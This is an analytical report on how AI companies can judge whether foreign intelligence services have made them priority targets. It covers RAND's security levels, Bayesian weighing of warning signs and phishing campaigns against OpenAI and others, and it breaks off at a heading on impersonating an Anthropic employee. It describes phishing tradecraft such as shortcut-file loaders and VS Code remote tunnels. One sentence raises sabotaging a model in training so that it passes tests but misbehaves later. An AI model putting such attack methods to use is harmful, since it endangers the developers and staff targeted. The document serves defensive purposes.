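# Signs that an AI developer has become a priority target for foreign intelligence

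## What a priority intelligence target is and what a security level promises

Companies that train the most capable AI models hold software, research and plans that foreign governments have reason to want. How hard a foreign intelligence service works to get them depends on how high the company ranks among the service's priorities. A *priority target* is an organisation against which an intelligence service commits sustained, specially assigned effort, rather than one it would exploit if the chance arose. Services keep their priorities secret, so an AI developer usually has to infer its standing from events it can see.

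Suppose a developer's security staff review the last quarter. Nine researchers received emails from someone who posed as a conference organiser and knew their recent papers. A recruiter nobody can trace offered two engineers well-paid consulting work. Scans of the company's remote-access servers doubled, and a group of paying customers turned out to share one forged identity. As far as anyone can tell, nothing was stolen. The company designed its protections two years ago to keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and the board wants to know whether they are adequate against the attackers it faces now.

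Each event has both a mundane explanation and an alarming one. To weigh them, staff need likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an event is if the developer is a priority target with how probable it is otherwise. They first need to know what kind of effort "priority" refers to and which attackers their current protections are designed to stop.

### How a company becomes a target

Intelligence services work from lists of things their governments want to know. The United States publishes the rules for drawing up its list in a directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*. The president and the national security adviser set the top tier. Cabinet departments and the agencies propose further priorities, subject experts decide between them, and the Director of National Intelligence approves the result. Agencies then label each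 collection requirement with the code of the priority it serves, and use the ranking to help decide how to divide collectors, analysts and money. The director can also change the list at short notice when a new issue emerges. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework perhaps the most important administrative tool in American intelligence.

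The last step in the chain is *tasking*, an instruction to an intelligence unit or contractor to collect information on a named target or subject. The NSA's *NIPF* (2003), an internal article from the American signals intelligence agency, describes a matrix that links intelligence issues to specific places or organisations. In principle, then, a company can be targeted by name or because it has information an agency wants about a wider subject, such as foreign progress in AI.

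China's services disclose no such rules, but outsiders have learned how some of their tasking works from the case of a contractor called i-Soon. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that American prosecutors had charged eight i-Soon staff and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with hacking offences. The charges remain unproven. The Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, and that these bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another. None of the victims it describes is an AI developer, but the alleged conduct helps to distinguish three degrees of attention.

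A *target of opportunity* is one that an attacker exploits because they happened to find a way in. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon sometimes broke into organisations on its own initiative and then tried to sell the stolen data to one bureau or another.

An intelligence service orders collection against a *routine target* but assigns ordinary staff and tools to the work. According to the indictment, an officer directed i-Soon in July 2018 to compromise several email accounts at a human rights organisation in Texas. The firm charged the equivalent of roughly $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox for this kind of work.

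A *priority target* has people assigned to it who keep trying after the first methods fail. The closest case in the indictment is an opponent of the Chinese government living in the United States. i-Soon allegedly attacked this person's accounts repeatedly between 2017 and 2019, on the orders of officers based in two cities. Even this was the work of a contractor, which took in tens of millions of dollars in total from all its customers in or around 2021.

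An organisation can become a priority target after an opportunistic break-in. i-Soon allegedly got into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation before it had a specific order to do so, then offered the access for sale, which brought "further interest and direction" from at least one Chinese agency. Opportunistic probing of a developer may likewise come before an order to target it, or may never lead to one.

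The i-Soon leak is also a reason not to read too much into the word "state". SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, an analysis of documents leaked from the firm in 2024, found that the company competed for low-value hacking contracts from many government agencies. An intrusion by such a contractor can be state-linked and still reflect a minor order from a provincial office.

### Wanting something and being able to take it

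NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual from the American standards agency, has organisations assess an adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately. Under the guide, organisations do not expect an attack from an adversary that knows it lacks the necessary capability, or from one that is not actively targeting them. For example, a criminal gang may badly want a frontier model but have no means of reaching it, while a great power's best hackers may have the means but be targeting a foreign navy instead.

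Security teams easily mistake an attacker's skill for a sign that the target is a priority. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a state that has already built its tools can run one more operation for far less than it spent developing them. An advanced intrusion may therefore be routine work. Nor do crude methods show that a target is unimportant. The indictment alleges that in 2017 i-Soon sent emails linking to a fake sign-in page to more than a hundred accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the American military's own intelligence service. The attempt failed, but few would call the agency an unimportant target.

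### What there is to take

The best-known target for theft is the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and avoids the cost of training it. Using reported figures, RAND put that cost at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

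Training methods are a different kind of asset, because a stolen method can improve every later model the thief trains, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Some methods can be explained in a few sentences, so a thief can get them from people who know them. Experts at the paper's workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, the use of people as sources, as the top threat.

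The remaining targets are source code, unreleased models and company plans. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that models still being tested inside a company are the real danger, because they are more advanced than anything on sale. It also warns that an intruder could sabotage a model during training so that it passes its tests but misbehaves later.

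An intelligence service may also target a developer for reasons other than stealing its technology. It can open accounts and use the product for hacking or propaganda. It can harass an employee who criticises its government, or read the policy team's emails to learn what the company will tell legislators about export controls. The i-Soon indictment alleges similar conduct against other victims. According to the indictment, the firm knocked a critical newspaper's website offline and later helped police look for the newspaper's readers inside China, and a former employee sent phishing emails to about 63 accounts at the US Commerce Department and its trade agency.

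These motives call for different protections, so a developer has to ask what foreign intelligence services want from it. Spies who want an employee's contacts among Chinese dissidents have little reason to attack the servers that hold the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a company might reasonably hold its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its training methods at the second if it judges that adversaries are more likely to go after the weights.

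### RAND's five attackers and five levels

A *security level* is a set of protections defined by the strongest class of attacker it should stop. Nevo and colleagues consulted some thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. Several developers' security policies also define their levels by the attackers each level should stop.

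| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget for one operation | What the attacker starts with | Promise of the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely thwart these |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 can likely thwart most |
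| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | SL3 can likely thwart these |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 can likely thwart most |
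| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most |

The figures are rough ceilings. "Securing AI Model Weights" describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so real operations will fall between them. An insider, such as a senior researcher, belongs in OC3 even with far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, because the insider's access makes up for the difference.

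RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, a company no longer relies on software alone at critical points and builds limits into hardware, including a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users, under protection equivalent to what the American government requires for its most sensitive secrets.

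The promise weakens as the attacker gets stronger. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that somebody "could plausibly" claim thwarts most operations. "Most" also describes operations taken one at a time. RAND gives no percentage, but if an SL4 system defeats nine in ten standard operations, its chance of stopping five independent attempts in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. A company that several services target, or that one service returns to every year, therefore gets less protection from SL4 than a company that faces a single attempt.

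### Why priority separates SL4 from SL5

The classes in the table describe operations, and one state can mount operations of several classes. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations (OC4) a year. Top-priority operations (OC5) are the "handful" that those same powers care about most, with ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget. A company moves from a standard target to a top-priority one only when the attacking government decides to make it one.

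A developer cannot tell which list it is on from evidence about an attacker's capability. A top cyber power with any interest in the company can mount either kind of operation, and could have done so last year. The developer has to estimate how much of that capability the state will use against it, so evidence of priority helps it judge whether SL4 is enough or it needs SL5. Priority also matters lower on the scale, since RAND counts capable hacker groups under OC2 when their attacks are untargeted or low-priority. The step from SL3 to SL4 depends more on capability, because SL4 has to withstand attackers with resources that only states have.

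Many foreign intelligence agencies can run standard operations, but a middling power does not gain a thousand experts and decades of prepared access by making an AI developer its top priority. Signs of intense interest therefore suggest that the developer needs SL5 only if they can be traced to one of the few states with such resources.

The experts disagreed most about this part of the scale. Some told RAND that the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. If the first group is right, evidence that a company is a priority target changes little once it has reached SL3. If the second group is right, the same evidence means that no level will keep the weights safe, and the developer has to ask whether it should hold such a model at all. RAND took a position between them. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently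 not possible" and expected the critical measures against the most capable attackers to take perhaps five years to develop and deploy. RAND's later design study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

### When a level is obsolete

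An *obsolete security level* is one whose assumed attacker is weaker or less committed than the attackers the developer probably now faces. Suppose a developer completes SL4 in the spring. In the autumn, the leaders of a top cyber power make obtaining that company's model weights their top intelligence requirement, and one of their agencies assigns a thousand people to the job for several years. SL4 is obsolete for this company from that day, even though its systems haven't changed, every control still works, and the attacker has learned no new techniques.

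An obsolete security level is different from a failed one. A company can be breached at a level that still fits its enemies, because it ran its controls badly or faced an operation the level was never meant to stop. It can also go years without a detected breach at a level that no longer fits. The definition includes the word "probably" because the developer in the example will never see the autumn decision, only the emails, job offers and scans that may follow from it.

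## How to infer attacker priority from what a defender can see

An AI developer trying to interpret odd emails, job offers and scans faces much the same problem as Cold War military analysts, who had to infer a hostile government's secret decisions from their visible consequences. The analysts' methods carry over to espionage, but a developer should expect fewer signs than a general would. An army cannot attack without moving men, fuel and ammunition, whereas a competent spy tries to leave no trace.

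### Indicators and rival explanations

An *indicator* is an observable event that is more likely if a given hypothesis is true, here that the developer is a priority target. American agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948, according to *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook by an analyst who specialised in warning of attack from 1949 to 1980. They based the lists on what any country must do before a war, and on the military doctrine of the country in question and its behaviour in recent crises. A developer can build a list in the same way, though it will find few confirmed cases to learn from.

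Grabo thought such lists had little value on their own. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the listed actions, and the best collectors will observe only some of those. She wanted analysts to ask how often each event had happened in peacetime, including during crises that did not lead to war, and how likely it was to happen for any reason other than preparation for war. Full national mobilisation is a strong indicator by this test, but a partial mobilisation in a calm period may be only an exercise.

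Asking how rare a sign is keeps a defender from treating it as proof of priority just because priority targets usually show it. Grabo observes that every crisis is made up of anomalies but that not every anomaly leads to a crisis. A priority target will very probably receive some carefully written phishing, but companies of no special interest receive it too, so receiving it does not mean that a developer is probably a priority target.

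Richards Heuer of the CIA built a procedure around this comparison. His book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives the example of a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor identify the illness. Evidence is *diagnostic* only if it changes the relative likelihood of the possible explanations. Heuer has analysts draw a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then work along each row and ask how well that item fits every hypothesis. They then try to eliminate hypotheses instead of confirming a favourite.

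The developer whose staff reviewed the last quarter might hypothesize that it is a priority target, a routine target, a victim of ordinary criminals, or a company that has recently improved its logging. The doubling of scans fits all four hypotheses, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. The emails to nine researchers fit the first two well and ordinary crime poorly. The untraceable recruiter fits an intelligence service, but also a consultancy that secretly pays for industry gossip.

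Psychologists who tested Heuer's grid have found little benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented police cases and asked whether a gang member or a street artist had made some graffiti. Participants who used the grid were no more consistent in their probabilities than those who used no technique, and both groups changed their minds less than the evidence warranted. The participants were not analysts, and the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy. But they also report an earlier test on working intelligence analysts, in which those told to use the grid were less consistent and marginally less accurate. Heuer's question about each row is still the right one, but the problem may be that analysts answer it with "consistent" or "inconsistent", vague ratings that different people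 interpret differently.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probabilities are less vague. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how he and other CIA analysts tried out a rule from probability theory for combining them:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Zlotnick's example is a foreign army that deploys troops to a border. An analyst who thinks this is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not gives it a ratio of 2, which doubles the odds on war. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

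To illustrate the rule with hypothetical numbers, suppose a developer starts with a 10 per cent belief that it is a priority target, which is odds of 1 to 9. Its staff then discover phishing aimed at a handful of its researchers. They judge that the probability of seeing such a campaign in any one quarter is 0.6 if the developer is a priority target and 0.2 if it is not. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 3, gives odds of 3 to 9. Belief therefore rises to 25 per cent, so the developer is still probably not a priority target.

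Some weeks later a second, independent sign appears, with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of 57 per cent. The probability at which the developer should rebuild its defences is a separate question, and depends on how much harm delay and false alarms would do.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the same two signs, an estimate of 2 per cent would rise to only 20 per cent, and one of 30 per cent would rise to 84 per cent. Grabo warned that analysts who start out disagreeing will tend to keep disagreeing by a similar margin, even if they interpret all the later evidence the same way.

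Some of the evidence that should go into the starting figure is a cause of targeting rather than a symptom of it. Zlotnick illustrates the difference with President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy meant the warnings to deter Moscow, so if they had any effect, they should have lowered the odds that missiles would be placed there. Someone applying the rule mechanically would have raised the odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were on their way. Zlotnick's solution was to judge directly how such evidence affects the odds. An AI developer's release of a model well ahead of its rivals' is also a cause, because it gives a foreign service a reason to move the company up its list.

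Grabo had doubts about the method. She thought its benefit came from breaking the problem down and finding out where colleagues disagreed, and that it hardly mattered whether analysts arrived at 75 or 65 per cent. She also thought statistical treatment could make poor data look better than they were. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of CIA projects that used the method, also records reservations, and calls the results on the Middle East less satisfying than those of its two other studies. Zlotnick replied to such critics that analysts who use words instead of numbers disagree just as much but hide it.

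There is no published count of how often priority and non-priority AI developers see each kind of event, so every ratio between those frequencies is someone's estimate. Calculating with these estimates doesn't make them more accurate, but it shows which ones the conclusion depends on.

### Signs that are not independent

The figure of 57 per cent assumed that the second sign was independent of the first. Suppose instead that both came from the same source. An outside researcher tells the developer about the phishing, and a week later a partner company warns the developer that it is under attack, based on the same researcher's notes. The partner would have sent this warning almost regardless of whether the developer was a priority target, so the warning's ratio is perhaps 1.2 instead of 4. The odds rise from 3:9 to 3.6:9, which gives a probability of 29 per cent, about half what staff would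 estimate if they missed the connection.

Heuer's chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* warns that several closely related reports may be no more informative than one, although their agreement makes people confident. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, users of Heuer's grid tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

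Separate discoveries can also overlap in what they rule out. If a developer is not a priority target, either nobody has singled it out or a service has made it a routine target. Zlotnick noticed the same problem in forecasts of invasion. By the time troops reach the border, threats and propaganda have already shown that the larger country is doing something. The remaining alternative to invasion is strong pressure short of war, which is almost as likely to bring troops to the border, so their arrival hardly changes the odds of invasion.

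In the illustration, the developer's initial 90 per cent chance of not being a priority target might consist of a 60 per cent chance that nobody has singled it out and a 30 per cent chance that it is a routine target. Narrow phishing might appear with probability 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The weighted average is still 0.2, so the first campaign still raises belief in priority to 25 per cent, but it also raises the chance of routine targeting to about 63 per cent. A second such campaign, unconnected with the first, has a ratio of only about 1.4, because a routine target would receive it nearly as often as a priority target. Belief in priority rises to 32 per cent, whereas a second ratio of 3 would have raised it to 50. The ratios for later campaigns fall towards 1.2. Staff who keep counting phishing emails will soon be sure that some service is interested in them, but will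 learn very little about how strong that interest is.

Grabo's favourite tool, a chronology, helps expose the simpler overlaps. She had analysts list every oddity by the date it happened, not the date someone reported it, and note the source where possible. This can show that five alerts from one month describe one event, or that three seemingly separate warnings came from one informant.

### Better monitoring and the meaning of silence

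Better monitoring finds more attacks even when the number of attacks hasn't changed. Suppose a developer improves its email monitoring and would now notice a narrow campaign with probability 0.8 if it is a priority target and 0.4 if it is not, because the new system also catches campaigns by criminals and minor contractors that staff used to miss. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 3 to 2, so the same sighting now raises the estimated chance that the developer is a priority target to only 18 per cent, instead of 25. Companies tend to buy monitoring when they are already worried, and the extra alerts then seem to confirm the worry. Staff should re-estimate both probabilities after every change in what they can detect, and should distrust any graph of incidents that spans such a change.

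The new detection system is still useful. It makes a quarter with few detections more reassuring, and it may record details, such as who else received an email or whether the sender tried again, that are better evidence of the attacker's priorities than the email itself.

The same rule applies when staff see no campaign, using the probabilities of not seeing one. If staff would notice a priority attacker in a given quarter with probability 0.6, they would miss it with probability 0.4, whereas a company that is not a priority target would have a quiet quarter with probability 0.8. The ratio is one half, so the belief that the company is a priority target falls from 10 to about 5 per cent. If the attacker is stealthier and staff would notice it with probability 0.25, the ratio is 0.75 to 0.8 and the belief falls only to about 9 per cent.

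| Illustrative case, starting from 10 per cent | Chance of a sighting if a priority target | Chance of a sighting if not | Belief after a sighting | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy attacker, original monitoring | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 5% |
| Noisy attacker, better monitoring | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18% | 4% |
| Stealthy attacker, original monitoring | 0.25 | 0.2 | 12% | 9% |

Waiting does not rule out a stealthy attacker. Four quiet quarters in a row would reduce the estimated probability of a noisy attacker to below 1 per cent, but that of a stealthy one only to about 8 per cent. These figures assume that each quarter is an independent test. Blind spots usually persist from one quarter to the next, so the true reduction is likely to be smaller.

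Heuer similarly argued that analysts should not reject the possibility of deception until they have disproved it or at least searched systematically for evidence, because evidence of a well-planned deception is unlikely to be readily at hand. Taken too far, this argument would justify any fear. Under Bayes' rule, noticing no attacks is only weak evidence against a stealthy attacker, but it is not evidence *for* one unless being a priority target somehow reduces the number of attacks a company notices.

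An absence of warning signs is reassuring only if staff could have seen them. Grabo distinguishes true negative indications, where analysts looked in the right place and the expected event had not happened, from a lack of information. She advises against the phrase "we have no evidence that" when the chances of getting the evidence were poor. She estimates that things are normal about 95 per cent of the time, so an office that reports "all normal" every week will nearly always be right, even if it has no information.

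In one of her examples, the Soviet Union assembled thousands of troops and the equipment of whole missile regiments to send to Cuba in 1962, and no rumour of their movement inside Soviet territory reached the West. Western agencies noticed only because the force then had to travel by ship. In another, East Germany closed the border inside Berlin in 1961 and took the West almost completely by surprise, although Western intelligence collection was thought to be best there.

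A developer's security team can usually search corporate email but not a researcher's personal account, a conversation at a conference or the network of a small supplier. Listing these blind spots matters because people tend to forget whatever is missing from the page. In an experiment that Heuer describes, experienced mechanics estimated how often different problems keep a car from starting, using a diagram from which the experimenters had removed three of the seven main groups of causes. The mechanics should have counted all the missing cases under "other problems", but they counted only about half.

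Heuer found that people tend to either accept or reject a doubtful report completely. If staff are only 70 per cent sure that the phishing was as narrow as it looked, the probability they assign to being a priority target should be about 19 per cent, between the 25 per cent for a confirmed sighting and the 5 per cent for no sighting. Zlotnick also points out that governments reconsider their decisions, so an item that bore on Soviet policy in January bears less on it in February. A campaign from two years ago is therefore better evidence of what an attacker wanted then than of what it wants now.

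### Features that raise the ratio

An event has a high likelihood ratio when it is common among priority targets and rare among all others, including routine targets. Features of an event that rule out chance do not always rule out routine intelligence work.

A short, well-chosen list of recipients mainly shows that the attacker did not reach the organisation by chance. Criminals who send phishing in bulk earn more by writing to everyone, whereas an attacker who writes to eight people on one research team must first find out who they are. In May 2024, the email security company Proofpoint observed a campaign with fewer than ten apparent targets, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint judged this and related campaigns extremely targeted, although the malware was not technically sophisticated. However, an attacker can draw up such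 a list in an afternoon from a company's publications and a professional networking site, so a narrow selection of recipients does little to show whether the organisation is a priority or a routine target.

Persistence after failure is stronger evidence that the developer is a priority target. An opportunist who is blocked tries another company, and an intelligence officer with a long list of routine targets has reason to do the same. Returning repeatedly with new methods takes time that the attacker could spend on other targets. Staff first need to check that a person is behind the repeated attempts, because automated tools retry for months without anyone deciding to continue. Criminals also persist when the prize is large enough.

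Simultaneous activity in several channels, such as phishing, a recruitment approach and an attempt on a supplier, suggests that someone is coordinating different specialists. Grabo's rule of thumb was that larger ventures have wider effects and cause anomalies in more fields of activity. But these events can also coincide by chance. If each of three kinds of event has a one-in-five chance of occurring in an ordinary quarter, at least two will occur in about one in ten quarters. The evidence is strong only if something connects the channels, such as a recruiter asking about the project named in the phishing emails.

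When an attacker puts great effort into work that is useful against only one target, that effort is hard to explain unless the target is a priority. An intelligence service that spends a year building a false identity to befriend one engineer cannot use that year on anyone else. Reusing advanced malware from earlier operations doesn't require that commitment. Technical sophistication has also become a weaker clue, since Anthropic has found that AI lets people with limited skill carry out complex attacks.

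The remaining feature is a shift by a known group away from its usual targets. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* (2025) follows a group it calls TA415, which American indictments describe as a private contractor in the Chinese city of Chengdu. In September 2024 the group was targeting aerospace, chemical, insurance and manufacturing companies. From July 2025, while the American and Chinese governments were negotiating over trade, it wrote to American specialists in trade and relations with China, in some emails posing as the chair of a congressional committee on competition with China. Such a change is informative because analysts can compare it with the group's past behaviour, which shows roughly what the group does when nobody has redirected it. They usually lack such a comparison.

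Proofpoint writes that the reasons for such shifts are often opaque, though the shifts suggest that the group's tasking has changed. A contractor may simply have found a new customer, since one contractor can serve many clients, as i-Soon did. Proofpoint also sees only part of any group's activity, so an apparent shift may partly reflect a change in what it could observe. A shift towards a sector is weak evidence of interest in any one organisation in it. An AI developer learns more if a group that used to attack shipping companies starts writing only to the developer's staff than if the group starts writing to the whole AI industry.

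### Why published cases are a biased sample

Staff who want to estimate any of these ratios will naturally turn to published incidents, most of which come from companies that sell security. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined how those companies choose what to publish. It drew on 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Firms investigate only some threats and publish only some of what they find. A researcher at one firm said that a case needs something unique, such as a previously unknown software flaw, to make it into a public report. The reports also serve as advertising, and Maschmeyer and colleagues expected firms to favour prominent victims from sectors that can pay for protection. Few of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society groups.

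AI developers are among the most prominent and richest victims, so the same incentives probably exaggerate their share of attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten narrow campaigns hit AI developers in a year and a hundred hit other companies, and that security firms publish five of each. A reader would conclude that half of all such campaigns are aimed at AI developers, when the true share is one in eleven. The unpublished cases are the dull ones, which staff need to estimate how often a company sees narrow phishing when it is *not* a priority target. Without them, staff will set that probability too low and every ratio too high. A rise in published cases is also an unreliable guide, because the volume of commercial reporting has grown very fast.

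Developers choose what to disclose about themselves as well. A company that blocks a foreign spy looks good when it says so, but one that suspects it lost something may keep quiet because of its lawyers and customers. Operations that nobody detects can't be published at all. Public cases therefore come disproportionately from attackers who failed or were careless, and largely omit the successful operations of patient services, which makes attackers look easier to detect than they are. A developer that takes its 0.6 from published cases will conclude after a quiet quarter that the danger has halved from 10 per cent to 5, even though the danger from a stealthy service has barely changed.

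## Phishing and impersonation aimed at staff and their contacts

Phishing leaves a fuller record than most espionage because the attacker has to send the victim something, and a mail filter can keep a copy. *Spear phishing* is sending deceptive messages written for particular recipients to steal their credentials or infect their devices. Because the attacker chooses the recipients, their jobs are often a developer's best clue to what a foreign service wants from it.

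### From a blocked email to a suspected state group

A company that filters email for many organisations can keep each message's recipient address, text, links, attachments and headers, which list the servers that handled the message. Analysts open the attachment on an isolated computer and watch which server the malware contacts. They search older cases for the same files, servers and attacker habits.

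Proofpoint published details of this kind about TA415, the contractor in Chengdu. The 2025 emails that posed as the committee chair came from free Zoho and Outlook accounts, with names that imitated an official House of Representatives address. Analysts found from the headers that the group consistently sent its mail through Cloudflare WARP, a service that hides the sender's internet address. The emails linked to a password-protected archive containing a shortcut file. Anyone who opened the file saw a corrupt PDF, while a script set up a remote connection through Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft program popular with programmers. The attackers could then browse the victim's files without any conventional malware.

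*Attribution*, the evidence-based judgement of who is behind an activity, involves several inferences. Shared servers and files connect new emails to old ones, which suggests a single operator. Traces of language in the documents and the history of the malware hint at where the operator comes from. To conclude that the operator works for a government, analysts usually need further evidence, such as an indictment or a long run of victims whom few besides a government would want to spy on. Proofpoint attributed the 2025 emails to TA415 with high confidence because it found several independent overlaps with the group's known servers, and the methods and targets fit the group's past activity. The link from TA415 to the Chinese state depends partly on American indictments, which are allegations, and on reports that indicted members claimed connections to the Ministry of State Security.

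Victims can count the same evidence twice when analysts use the choice of victims to identify the attacker. Suppose a security company judges a group to be Chinese partly because it attacks people China would want to spy on. A developer among the victims can't treat that attribution as separate confirmation that China is interested in it, because the attack on the developer helped produce the attribution. Only the evidence from servers, files and language is new information.

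### The 2024 emails to OpenAI staff

Cisco's security research arm, Talos, first described SugarGh0st in November 2023. SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan, a program that lets somebody else control the infected computer. Talos suspected that its operators spoke Chinese because of the author and editor names stored in decoy documents, the malware's ancestry, and the choice of Uzbekistan's foreign ministry as a target. The ancestry is weak evidence by itself. A Chinese group wrote the parent program, Gh0st RAT, but the source code has been public since 2008, so anybody can build a variant.

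Over the following months, Proofpoint saw only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns. Their targets included an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government organisation. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* describes the May 2024 campaign, which had fewer than ten apparent targets. The attackers used a free email account to send them an AI-themed message with a zip file attached. A shortcut file inside displayed a harmless document while hidden code installed SugarGh0st, which could record keystrokes and send data to the attackers' server. Proofpoint did not name the AI organisation it had connected the recipients to.

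OpenAI identified itself as a target that October. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support, and the attachment, "some problems.zip", contained a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. OpenAI learned of the campaign in May from an outside source, which it calls credible but does not name. The source's security team had seen the group email some employees at their corporate and personal accounts. OpenAI then contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted, and found that its existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. It credits Proofpoint for the picture of the email, which links the two reports, but does not say that Proofpoint was the source of the tip.

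Elsewhere OpenAI writes more broadly that its systems blocked the emails before they reached employees' inboxes. But its detailed finding covers only corporate email, and a company's filters don't normally protect employees' personal accounts. So the evidence that the attack failed is stronger for corporate accounts than for personal ones.

OpenAI, which also found ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure, calls SweetSpecter a suspected China-based adversary. Proofpoint had confirmed traces of the Chinese language in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further intelligence to support the attribution. It named the group "UNK_SweetSpecter", using a prefix for activity it has not seen enough of to give a permanent number. It thought the attackers were probably after non-public information about generative AI, but said it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with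 high confidence. Neither company identified an agency that might have ordered the work.

The attackers chose their targets carefully but put little into the campaign. The message made sense only for people connected with ChatGPT, and the sender asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". But it would have taken only an afternoon to write, and almost all the addresses in the SugarGh0st campaigns appeared to be publicly available. The shortcut file was nearly identical to the ones Talos had described six months earlier. Proofpoint says another component was first seen in February 2022 and had appeared in other attacks. An attacker with a large budget for OpenAI could have afforded tools that filters were less likely to recognise.

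All this fits a routine operation better than a specially assigned one, although intelligence services also send crude phishing to important targets. A second attempt on the same people, with new tools and a new story, would have been stronger evidence that they were a priority, but neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI describes one.

Proofpoint also pointed to the campaign's timing. On 8 May 2024, Reuters reported that the American government was moving to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and Proofpoint suggested that such restrictions might lead Chinese-aligned hackers to target people with inside knowledge. But Proofpoint first observed the malicious files that same day, so the attackers had presumably chosen their recipients and written the decoy before the article appeared. The article is therefore unlikely to have prompted the campaign, though a longer-running dispute over access could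 have.

### When a change of targets suggests new orders

OpenAI believed this was the first public report of SweetSpecter targeting an American AI company. Earlier reports had described the group as focusing on political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The change in reported targets may mean that the group had received a new order.

Malware can spread from group to group, so an attack on an AI company using SugarGh0st doesn't necessarily mean that an existing group has changed its targets. Cisco Talos took Proofpoint's report as a sign that attackers were adopting the program more widely. Proofpoint had some evidence that the operator was the same as in an earlier campaign, because the domain that controlled the malware had briefly shared a hosting address with a domain from that campaign. The record is also short. Proofpoint's earlier examples were a phone company, a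 media organisation and a government body, and after so few and such varied victims, almost any new one would look like a departure.

In September 2024, before it turned to trade specialists, TA415 was already using the Visual Studio Code technique and a loader program that Proofpoint calls WhirlCoil. The same loader appeared in the emails to those specialists the following summer. Because the tools stayed largely the same while the victims changed, analysts could be fairly confident that they were watching one group with new targets rather than two groups.

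The group also kept up the new targeting. In July 2025 it posed as the US-China Business Council and invited people to a closed-door briefing. In July and August it posed as the committee chair, John Moolenaar, and asked for comments on draft sanctions legislation. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports a House panel's statement that the emails in Moolenaar's name went to people at government agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government. These organisations have little in common except their part in US-China trade policy, which the two governments were then negotiating.

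That common subject suggests what the attackers wanted to know, and Proofpoint judged that a main aim was probably to learn where economic relations were heading. The subject is much weaker evidence about any one recipient. Attackers could target a law firm because it advised a client on tariffs for six months, then drop it when the talks ended.

### Impersonating an Anthropic employee

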